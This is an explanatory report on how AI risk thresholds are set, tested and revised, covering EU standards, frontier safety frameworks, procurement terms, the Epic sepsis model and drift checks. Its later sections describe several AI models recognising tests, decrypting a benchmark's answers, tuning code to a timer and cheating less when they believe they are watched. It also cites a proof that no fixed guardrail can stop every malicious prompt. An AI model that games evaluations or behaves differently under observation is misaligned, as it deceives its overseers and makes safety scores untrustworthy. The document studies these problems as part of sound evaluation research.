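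A standard that covers every sector can hardly set a single limit, but leaving the limit out of prEN 18228 fits poorly with the Commission's review criteria. The Commission's reviewers check that a standard is clear enough to prevent arbitrary choices, and that its tests are reproducible and can verify compliance objectively. A provider that followed prEN 18228 and chose a limit of 25% could still claim to comply, and a regulator who objected would have to base the objection on the Act itself.

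The Commission could write its own "common specifications" if it found the finished standards inadequate. It told the Ombudsman in its reply that it had no plans to do so at that stage.

Accuracy and the qualities around it belong to a separate series, prEN 18229, whose parts changed during 2026:

| Part | In February 2026 | After the rearrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Logging |
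| 2 | Accuracy and robustness | Transparency |
| 3 | None | Human oversight |
| 4 | None | Accuracy |

The first three new titles come from Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July list from Luxembourg's government quality portal. The fourth comes from StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in a catalogue of standards projects. The old and new numbers are easy to mix up. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the German standards body's catalogue, lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness" but describes it as covering transparency. The May draft of prEN 18228 also uses the old title for Part 1. A contract that cites "prEN 18229-2" should include the date and the full title.

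### NIST leaves the tolerance open

NIST's framework is voluntary, so following it creates no legal presumption under the AI Act. Under the framework, organisations set their own risk tolerance. They should apply any existing limits from law or their industry, and otherwise define a reasonable tolerance themselves. But if a risk is unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already happening, they should safely stop development and deployment until they can manage it.

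The European and American approaches are more alike than they seem, because both let the organisation set the figure. Under the AI Act, however, a provider must define its metrics and thresholds before testing, document them and answer to an authority that can disagree. NIST's American framework is more explicit that a risk management framework may not be readily applicable where nobody can yet specify a tolerance. A housing office using NIST's framework could also choose never to write down its 10% limit, and an applicant would then have no stated limit to hold the office to.

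### Developers and their safety frameworks

Companies that build the most capable models worry about rare catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. They can't estimate the rate of such events from past cases, so many have published frontier safety frameworks, which tie safeguards to what a model can do.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a framework should work. The company first states its risk tolerance, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then sets a threshold for a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard for its safeguards. If the model reaches the threshold, the safeguards must meet the standard, and if they can't, the company pauses development or deployment.

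Suppose a company considers a model dangerous once it helps novices complete half the steps of a hazardous laboratory procedure, and then requires its safeguards to stop 999 out of 1,000 attempts to get that help. If people make 1,000 serious attempts a year, one would succeed on average. Others can tell whether the company considers that acceptable only if it states how much risk it will tolerate.

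In practice, thresholds are usually set in words rather than numbers. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI counts a model's biological capability as "High" if it could meaningfully help people with basic training to create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model at that level needs strong safeguards before release. At the next level, "Critical", the safeguards must be in place during development. The comparison with 2021 is helpful because it keeps the baseline from rising with each new model. But the company must still decide which test results show "meaningful" help.

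Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice found anywhere on each criterion:

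| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The ceiling is the most useful figure in the study, because it means a company could score three times the median by adopting commitments its competitors have already made. The large gap in governance is particularly hard to excuse, because appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor requires no new science. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit.

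The worst threshold scores were for defining risk tolerance. Every company scored below 25%, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Several companies also measure their risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. If every company follows this rule, one careless release can loosen the standard for all of them, although a company may reasonably think that its restraint achieves little if a rival offers the same dangerous help.

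The percentages need some caution, partly because strong governance can make up for a missing risk tolerance in a composite score. Siméon Campos, one of the scorers, also helped write the earlier framework that the criteria follow. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement and that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company might also do more or less than it has written down. Stelling and colleagues publish their reasoning for all 780 scores, so a company can dispute a particular one.

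Companies revise these documents, and the scores apply to the versions that existed in late 2025. Stelling and colleagues had already found that companies had weakened some commitments without clearly explaining why. In February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped its promise to pause whenever safeguards fell short and introduced regular risk reports. A promise to pause is easier to check, though readers may find the reports more informative.

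The frameworks now have some legal force. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, signatories must give the authorities a framework. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that they must also divide up four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. However, according to the European Parliament's timeline, only a harmonised standard gives the presumption of conformity, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for these models.

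California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for developers that violate their own, which gives them a reason to write vague ones. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. It sets no numerical threshold for probability and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

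New York will require published frameworks from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor can check whether safeguards stopped 999 of 1,000 attempts, but can do little to verify a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

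### From test report to contract

Unlike regulators and affected people, buyers can refuse to sign a contract. The housing office rejects System B for breaching its 10% limit and decides to buy System A. But the test report covers only one version of the software, tested on one set of old applications, so the office needs a contract that covers what it will actually receive.

| What the report shows | What it leaves open | Contract condition |
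|---|---|---|
| 50 errors in 1,000 cases | Whether the vendor will deliver the version tested | The contract names the version, and any change requires a new test |
| 5% errors in each group | Whether this year's applicants resemble earlier ones | The system must pass a test on recent applications before it goes live |
| One error rate for all mistakes | How many eligible families it refuses | Wrongful refusals have their own limit |
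| Errors counted against past decisions | Whether those decisions were right | Two caseworkers judge each test case separately, and a third settles disagreements |

For the test before launch, the office picks 400 recent second-language applications at random and does not show them to the vendor. It wants the whole 95% interval for the error rate to be below 10%, which allows at most 28 errors, or 7%. A system with a true error rate of 5% would pass about 97% of the time, and one with a true rate of exactly 10% would pass about 2% of the time. The contract should state the limit as 28 errors, because if it said only "error rate below 10%", the vendor could argue that 39 errors was a pass.

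The office also has to decide what happens if the system later breaches the limit, and the contract has to provide for checks after launch. A common remedy is to reduce the fee. Suppose the office pays €10,000 a month and deducts 5%, or €500, for any month in breach. If the system wrongly refuses six families that month, and each loses the €17,500 that the office estimated for a lost home, the families lose €105,000 and receive none of the €500.

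A better remedy would stop automated refusals immediately and make the vendor pay for caseworkers to reopen every refusal since the last successful test. This could still come too late for a family that has already lost its home, but the vendor's money would go towards correcting mistakes. The vendor would also have a reason to report problems early, because fewer cases would then need reopening.

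The EU's model contract clauses for public bodies buying AI, updated in 2025, provide a structure for such conditions but leave the parties to fill in the accuracy levels. A large city can negotiate those levels, commission its own tests and refuse the deal. A small charity usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms, and may not have 400 suitable cases to test on. Small buyers therefore have the most to gain from a standard that fixes the test procedure, because they could rely on results they couldn't produce themselves.

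### Who writes the standards?

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, an applicant whom System A refuses will have a right to an explanation of the software's role in the decision and the main reasons for the decision. As adopted in 2024, the Act also makes providers of most Annex III systems file their instructions for use in a public database, so the applicant might be able to find the declared accuracy of 95%. These provisions help people challenge a decision, but they give applicants no say over the 10% limit. To influence that limit, applicants would need a say in the office's process or in the committees that write the standards.

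National standards bodies appoint the experts on JTC 21 and cast the votes. Four EU-funded groups represent wider interests: Small Business Standards, the consumer group ANEC, the environmental coalition ECOS and the trade union confederation ETUC. They have some influence, since Small Business Standards chairs the working group drafting the risk management standard and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness.

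Taking part in standard-setting is expensive. In a presentation to standards officials in January 2026, ETUC (2026) complained that only "professional" standardisers could afford it. ETUC said it doesn't have 34 experts, one for each national member with a vote, and that its formal right to give an opinion has "limited teeth". Its EU operating grant averages €366,000 a year and covers standards of every kind, not only AI.

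In July 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominated the AI standards work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. It also argued that the public should be able to see who writes harmonised standards because they form part of EU law, as the EU's Court of Justice has held.

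The European Commission replied that a standard gains legal effect only when the Official Journal cites it, so the court's rulings on access don't cover drafts or minutes. It added that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. It defended industry's role, arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. On the question of balance, it cited a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

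That survey is weaker evidence than it sounds. According to the ETUC newsletter, 146 of 195 eligible participants answered, and they were not guaranteed to be representative. If just over half of the 146 came from outside industry, and everyone who didn't answer worked for a company, only about 38% of eligible participants would be from outside industry. "Independents" might also include consultants with corporate clients. The Commission says it cannot see experts' professional affiliations on the committee's platform, which shows only the national body that appointed them.

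The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration, because the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of their standards and is working to involve civil society. She still suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness. The complaint made a stronger case about the committee's secrecy than about its domination by large companies, which nobody outside the committee can establish because the relevant information is confidential.

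Efforts to finish standards faster have put further pressure on participation. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that an AI standard could skip its final vote if the enquiry went well. They called the measure exceptional and temporary, and said the enquiry remained open to everyone. But when a standard skips the final vote, comments from the enquiry can't be addressed until the next version. In the meantime, providers could gain the presumption of conformity from a text in which a tenants' group had already spotted a flaw.

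### Letting the public choose weights

The OECD's Better Life Index, which compares countries on 11 topics such as health and housing, lets each visitor set the weights and see how the ranking changes. AI scores could easily do the same, which would show people what their preferences imply. But each person would get their own ranking, and a lender has to choose one system for all its customers.

*WeBuildAI* (2019), by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, describes a system developed with a Pittsburgh charity that passes donated food on to local organisations. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each compared pairs of possible deliveries, and the researchers used their answers to model each person's priorities, such as distance or local poverty. For every new donation, the models ranked the possible recipients and the system combined the rankings with a Borda count. Participants also decided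 how much say each group should have, and gave the charity's staff the most.

When people are asked to choose the weights, the result can depend on how their answers are combined. In the lender's comparison, the fairer System B wins if fairness has more than 28.6% of the weight. Suppose 60 of 100 customers would give fairness 20%, and the other 40 would give it 60%. The average is 36%, so B wins, but if each customer votes for the system that their own weights favour, A wins by 60 to 40. The 40 may well be the customers who expect to be wrongly refused. A lender that consults the public should therefore announce beforehand how it will combine the answers, and set a minimum level of fairness that a majority vote can't override.

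### Is acceptable risk the same as trustworthiness?

In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2024) argue that the Act treats an AI system as trustworthy when its risks are acceptable, and that it leaves experts to judge what is acceptable. After reviewing research on trust in public institutions and AI, they conclude that this idea of trust is too simple. Citizens' trust in an automated benefits decision, for example, may depend on the agency behind it as well as on the software. The EU could therefore certify systems that people still distrust, or encourage people to trust systems that don't deserve it.

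One reply is that the law should make systems deserve trust and leave people to form their own attitudes. If System A's errors are rare, fairly distributed and open to appeal, relying on it may be justified even if a survey finds that applicants dislike it. On this view, public distrust is a reason to explain the system better, not evidence that the threshold is wrong. This is a good objection to using trust as the test, but it doesn't show that acceptable risk is enough. If the office using System A never answered appeals, relying on the system would be less justified, even though its error rate would be the same.

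Defenders of expert judgement also point out that passengers don't vote on the failure rates of aircraft parts. Most people can't assess a confidence interval, and people at a public meeting may pay more attention to a vivid rare case than to a common one. That is a good reason to let experts estimate the risk, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how many wrongful refusals a family should have to tolerate for a faster service, since a statistician has no special knowledge of that. In most Annex III cases, the first expert to judge the risk acceptable works for the company selling the system.

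Besides its risk calculation, the Act requires human oversight, gives people a right to an explanation and makes public bodies assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. These duties answer part of the objection, but none of them gives the people affected a vote on the threshold.

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt suggest a remedy in a second paper, *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). They propose standards that require a minimum of testing, documentation and public reporting, so that people with local legitimacy can decide hard moral questions such as what fairness requires. They think standards bodies lack the democratic standing to settle these questions, but they don't want the bodies to avoid them and leave them to developers either. For the housing office, the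 proposal would mean publishing both groups' error rates, the number of wrongful refusals and the reasons for the 10% limit before the council votes on the contract.

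## Why the metrics lose validity and how they are revised

If the council approves the contract, the housing office will rely on an error rate of 5%, measured on one version of System A with applications from one period. That figure can become unreliable even if nobody made a mistake, because the applicants may change, the vendor may update the software, or the test may stop measuring what it used to. Some metrics are also poor evidence from the start, as US hospitals learned from a sepsis warning system.

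### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

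Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUC of only 0.63. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It caught the other 843, so about 12% of its alerts were correct, and staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the model and found a similar AUC of 0.65.

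The gap came mostly from the definition of sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore do well by predicting what doctors already suspected. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but it didn't use the definition that matters to patients. The score had weak construct validity from the beginning, rather than losing it through drift, and this became clear only when outsiders tested it.

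Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems:

| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
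| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, but most of its alerts are still false. The last column shows patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before they had a blood count. The model gives no reliable score for these patients, so hospitals should not assume that the AUC covers them.

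The result also depends on what counts as one prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 for the second version when each hospital stay counts once, but 0.62 when every score the model produced is counted. With every score counted, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. A vendor could appear to have improved its product by switching from counting scores to counting stays.

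A metric can stay in use after evidence emerges against it. According to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still running the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

### Changed patients, and a drift check

The same model also faced a sudden change in its patients. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19. The number of patients fell by 35%, partly because hospitals cancelled planned operations, but daily alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. After nurses at the University of Michigan complained, the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020. The study didn't measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct, but by April a threshold that had produced a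 manageable number of alerts in January was producing more than the staff could handle.

A common check for this kind of change is the population stability index:

index = Σ(a − e) × ln(a/e)

Here e is the share of cases expected in a group, a is the actual share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the bank tested its loan system on applicants in three income bands, and the mix has since changed:

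| Income band | Share in the test (e) | Share now (a) | (a − e) × ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Low | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.14 |
| Total | | | 0.24 |

By a rule of thumb from credit scoring, an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so 0.24 is just short of a large change. The main advantage of the index is speed, because the bank can see today who is applying but needs two years to learn who repaid.

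The index shows that the mix has changed, but not whether the system has got worse. If the system errs on 2% of high-income applicants, 5% of middle-income ones and 10% of low-income ones, its overall error rate rises from 4.5% to 6.1%. If the mix changed in the opposite direction, the index would still be 0.24, but the overall error rate would fall. If the system errs on 5% of applicants in every band, the overall rate doesn't change.

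The index can also stay at zero while the system's predictions get worse. For example, a recession may make middle-income borrowers default more often without changing the mix of applicants. An index based on income also won't detect a change in applicants' ages. With small samples the index is noisy. If the bank looked at only 20 new applicants, the index would exceed 0.1 in 37% of samples even if the population hadn't changed.

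The usual cut-offs also do not show how much a change matters. For the share of patients with a sepsis alert, the index is only about 0.10 in the COVID-19 weeks, but a hospital switched the alerts off because of that change.

### Updates

An update can make an old alert threshold meaningless by changing the scale of the scores. The Michigan study of the first version of Epic's sepsis model used a threshold of 6. On the second version's scale, hospitals need a threshold between 14 and 37, depending on the site, to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

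Somebody has to install a new version of hospital software, but a company that uses a language model over the internet may get an update without doing anything. Its test report will then describe a model it no longer uses.

### Saturated and leaked tests

A test is saturated when so many systems score near the top that their scores no longer distinguish them. If two systems get 97% and 98% on 1,000 questions, they differ by only ten questions. If the answer key is wrong on 20, the ranking may be due to those errors. One remedy is a stricter rule. Kelly and colleagues, for example, require 16 right answers in a row, which separates systems that look alike on single tries.

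Leaks raise scores in a way that is harder to spot. If 30% of the questions have leaked and a system gets all of those right, but only 60% of the others, it will score 72%. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) documents a case involving BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. The benchmark's answers had spread through academic papers, blog posts and code-sharing sites, where a model could come across them while searching. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 also worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Keeping the questions out of the training data would not have prevented this, because the model got the answers during the test.

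### Optimising for the score

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. A score usually reflects other things besides the quality it is meant to measure, and these are often easier to improve.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gives an example from a programming benchmark. The task was to make a piece of code faster, and the test timed one function. Claude Fable 5.2 moved an unusual amount of work outside the timed function and tuned its solution to the test cases. The timer would record faster code, though a user might wait just as long.

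Test scores can become inflated without anyone cheating. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model that are equally good, and the chance error in each test score is typically two percentage points. The developer will release the version with the best score, which will be about 3.7 points too high on average. A fresh test would remove this error, but only until the developer starts using it to choose between versions.

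### Systems that recognise a test

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions when the software detected a laboratory test. Language models can also detect tests, without being programmed to. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of the six models examined. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

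A model's recognition of a test affects its score only if it changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the results.

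peralice measured the effect directly, on a test that offers a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line to say that the test belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate only fell from 57% to 53%. The same test therefore measured something different after the update. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

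*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar real situations where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results if the stated purpose was right and lowered them if it was wrong. For instance, an agent that thinks a test is about finishing the job may push past a restriction that it would respect in real use.

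The two findings may be compatible, because peralice's line also hinted at the purpose of the test. But they rule out a simple correction. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that test recognition can turn safety scores into optimistic upper bounds, whereas OpenAI's scores were too pessimistic. A regulator who subtracted five points from every safety score would therefore adjust some of them in the wrong direction.

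*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) at least lets testers measure the problem, by estimating both how well a model spots tests and how easy a particular test is to spot. Comparing test results with real use, as OpenAI has started to do routinely, gives better evidence, but outsiders rarely have the data.

### New kinds of system

Some metrics fail because people apply them to systems their designers didn't anticipate. An accuracy score for a chatbot's answers doesn't cover an AI agent that deletes files, and a score for one agent may not cover a team of agents.

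HIVEMIND's *Trustworthy AI is becoming harder to define* (2026) describes this problem for groups of agents that write software together. Researchers in the EU-funded project examined whether eight such systems could check their work, diagnose faults, recover, adapt, anticipate problems and withstand them. Support for these abilities was uneven, and diagnosis was largely missing. Most existing safeguards examine the agents' code, so a group could pass every code test without being able to identify which agent had caused a failure. Researchers have not yet agreed on indicators for measuring these abilities.

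### A grade that moves by itself

AILuminate grades chatbots relative to a reference system, so an unchanged chatbot can get a different grade when the reference changes. A chatbot that breaks the rules in 0.45% of its answers falls from "Very Good" to "Good" if the reference system's rate drops from 1.0% to 0.4%, because the chatbot's rate goes from 0.45 to 1.125 times the reference.

The grade can also stay the same when a chatbot gets worse. If the next generation of small models was worse and raised the reference rate to 2.0%, a chatbot could double its own rate to 0.9% and still be graded "Very Good".

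Relative grades have an advantage when the test changes. If harder prompts double every violation rate, including the reference rate, the ratios and grades stay the same, whereas some unchanged chatbots would now fail a fixed limit of 0.5%. Publishing the violation rate, the reference rate and the test version next to the grade would let a buyer see which had changed.

### Monitoring and retesting

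Revision starts with monitoring after release, which the EU AI Act will require for high-risk systems. *Coverage of LLM Trustworthiness Metrics in the Current Tool Landscape*, a survey by Helmer, Stein and colleagues from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, found 43 metrics suitable for monitoring language models and 23 tools that calculate at least one of them. No tool came close to covering all 43, and 11 were in no tool. The 11 missing metrics included a check for sycophancy and two metrics for whether an agent uses its tools correctly and whether it reaches its goal. Only four metrics addressed privacy, compared with 28 for robustness.

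The five metrics that appeared in the most tools all use a language model as judge. This creates a second source of drift, because updating the judge can change the score of an unchanged system. Helmer and colleagues searched in April 2025 and expected their survey to become outdated quickly. They left out most commercial tools because these lacked public documentation. They also cite a 2024 survey in which most small and medium-sized German companies relied on users to notice and report errors, which can work only for errors that users can recognise.

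Monitoring is of little use unless somebody has decided in advance what will prompt a new test. The housing office could write a list like this into its contract:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model, its instructions or its tools | Test the old and new versions on the same cases |
| The drift index or the refusal rate crosses a set level | Test on recent applications |
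| Several complaints describe the same failure | Add cases of that kind to the test |
| Test questions appear online, or most systems score near the top | Replace the questions |
| The certificate expires | Repeat the full test |

Like software, tests need version numbers. When a new version arrives, testers should run it alongside the old one for a while so that they can compare scores across versions. Suppose a system scored 90 on the old test last year, and an updated system scores 84 on the new test this year. If last year's system scores 82 on the new test, the update has gained two points, despite the lower score. The conversion is not exact for every system, because one that had memorised the old questions will fall further than the rest, but that is also useful to know.

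The four health systems used such an overlap for Epic's sepsis model. While the second version raised the alerts, the first ran silently on the same patients, with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84. If they had instead compared the second version's results with the first version's AUC of 0.63 from 2021, they would have mixed the effect of a better model with the effects of different patients and a different definition of sepsis.

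The comparison still had a weakness, because only one version could influence the doctors. An alert may prompt a doctor to order tests and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so the alert can be counted as correct partly because of the orders it prompted. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates, which suggests that the effect was small.

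For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also approve changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the intended changes, how it will test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. For example, a maker of X-ray software might get approval to retrain the software for new scanners as long as it still finds at least 80% of collapsed lungs. Training it to detect tumours would need a new application.

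Such plans let improvements reach patients sooner and set the pass mark before anyone knows the result. But the manufacturer runs the later tests itself. If it uses the same test images for every update, it will gradually select versions that suit those images, so the plan should require new test images.

### NIST's proof that guardrails need updating

Attackers give developers another reason to keep revising. In June 2026 NIST announced a proof by one of its scientists that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every malicious prompt. The proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of rules can't prove every mathematical truth.

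The argument treats guardrails as a checker that verifies statements about forbidden prompts. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to one makes another. But only finitely many computer programs are n bits or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. So there are infinitely many forbidden prompts that no program that short can print.

Suppose the checker could verify this for some prompt. A simple program could search through all prompts and proofs until the checker confirmed one, and then print that prompt. For large n, this program would be shorter than n bits, because writing n takes only about log₂ n bits. It would then have printed a prompt that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. So the checker can't verify some truths about forbidden prompts. Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit the length of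 a prompt.

Vassilev concludes that some prompts will get past any fixed guardrails. The proof doesn't show how many such prompts there are, how to find them or how often an attack will succeed, and it doesn't address drift or fairness. The step from the theorem to a successful attack needs care because the unverifiable truth concerns the length of programs, and a guardrail that blocked every prompt would stop every attack. The steady supply of new attacks is at least as strong a practical reason for updating.

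An attack success rate of zero describes only the attacks that the testers tried, so it should be reported with a date and an account of their effort. NIST recommends a constant search for new attacks, regular updates and preparation for quick recovery, to make a successful attack require more resources than attackers have.

### When is a changed system a new one?

When developers constantly update their systems, regulators have to decide whether an old approval still applies. Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. According to Recital 128, a system modified in this way counts as new and needs a new assessment. Changes that the provider planned and assessed beforehand do not require one, which resembles the FDA's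 approach.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) gives the example of software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After a disease outbreak, the provider retrains it nightly for a month, adds new fairness rules and changes its explanations. Its accuracy stays the same, and the provider insists it is still the same system. Many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment.

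Ferrario's answer uses a criterion from an earlier paper, *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025). Under it, a system remains the same if it has the same function, must meet the same trustworthiness requirements, and meets them to the same level. The emergency software would probably count as new, because its requirements changed.

Ferrario proposes measuring trustworthiness with a composite score that has a few broad levels, such as high, medium and low. A small dip in accuracy would leave the system at the same level, but a drop to a lower level would prompt a reassessment. Ferrario argues for a composite because separate triggers for every quality would cause constant false alarms. Ferrario also warns that vague rules encourage providers to avoid reassessment because it is expensive. A published rule would make it harder to avoid.

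The proposal brings back the problem of compensation, because small gains on several other qualities could offset a large fall in fairness, and nobody would reassess the system. A separate minimum score for each quality would catch such a fall without triggering a reassessment after every small change.

Under the Act, a substantial modification requires a change to the system, so unaltered software can't qualify, however much its applicants have changed, and post-market monitoring has to catch the decline instead. Ferrario's criterion is useful here because a fall in the level is enough to count as a substantial modification. Taken literally, though, the criterion also counts a rise, and having to repeat the assessment after every marked improvement would discourage providers from making improvements.

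### What revision costs

Every revision makes comparison over time harder. If a benchmark replaces its questions each year, a buyer can compare this year's systems with each other but can't easily tell whether they are safer than last year's. Retesting is also harder for small organisations. A charity that struggled to find enough cases for one test may be unable to repeat it every time the vendor releases an update.

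A revision can also conceal a lower standard. Suppose an update raises System A's error rate among second-language applicants to 11%, above the housing office's limit of 10%. The office then removes applications with handwritten documents, where most of the errors occur, from its test. The measured rate falls to 8% and the system passes. The limit is still 10% and the published figures show an improvement, but applicants who send handwritten documents are worse off than before the update.

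The office could have an honest reason for the new test, such as no longer accepting handwritten documents. Outsiders can judge that reason only if they know about the change. The office should therefore publish the results of both the old and new tests for at least one round, and avoid changing the test and the limit at the same time.

Statistical agencies face the same difficulty with inflation. They regularly update the basket of goods whose prices they track as buying habits change, and they link the old and new baskets by pricing both for the same period. An AI benchmark could link its versions by keeping the same small set of secret questions in every version. Those questions would be the most valuable to leak, so someone other than the developers would have to hold them, and each use would make them a little less secret.
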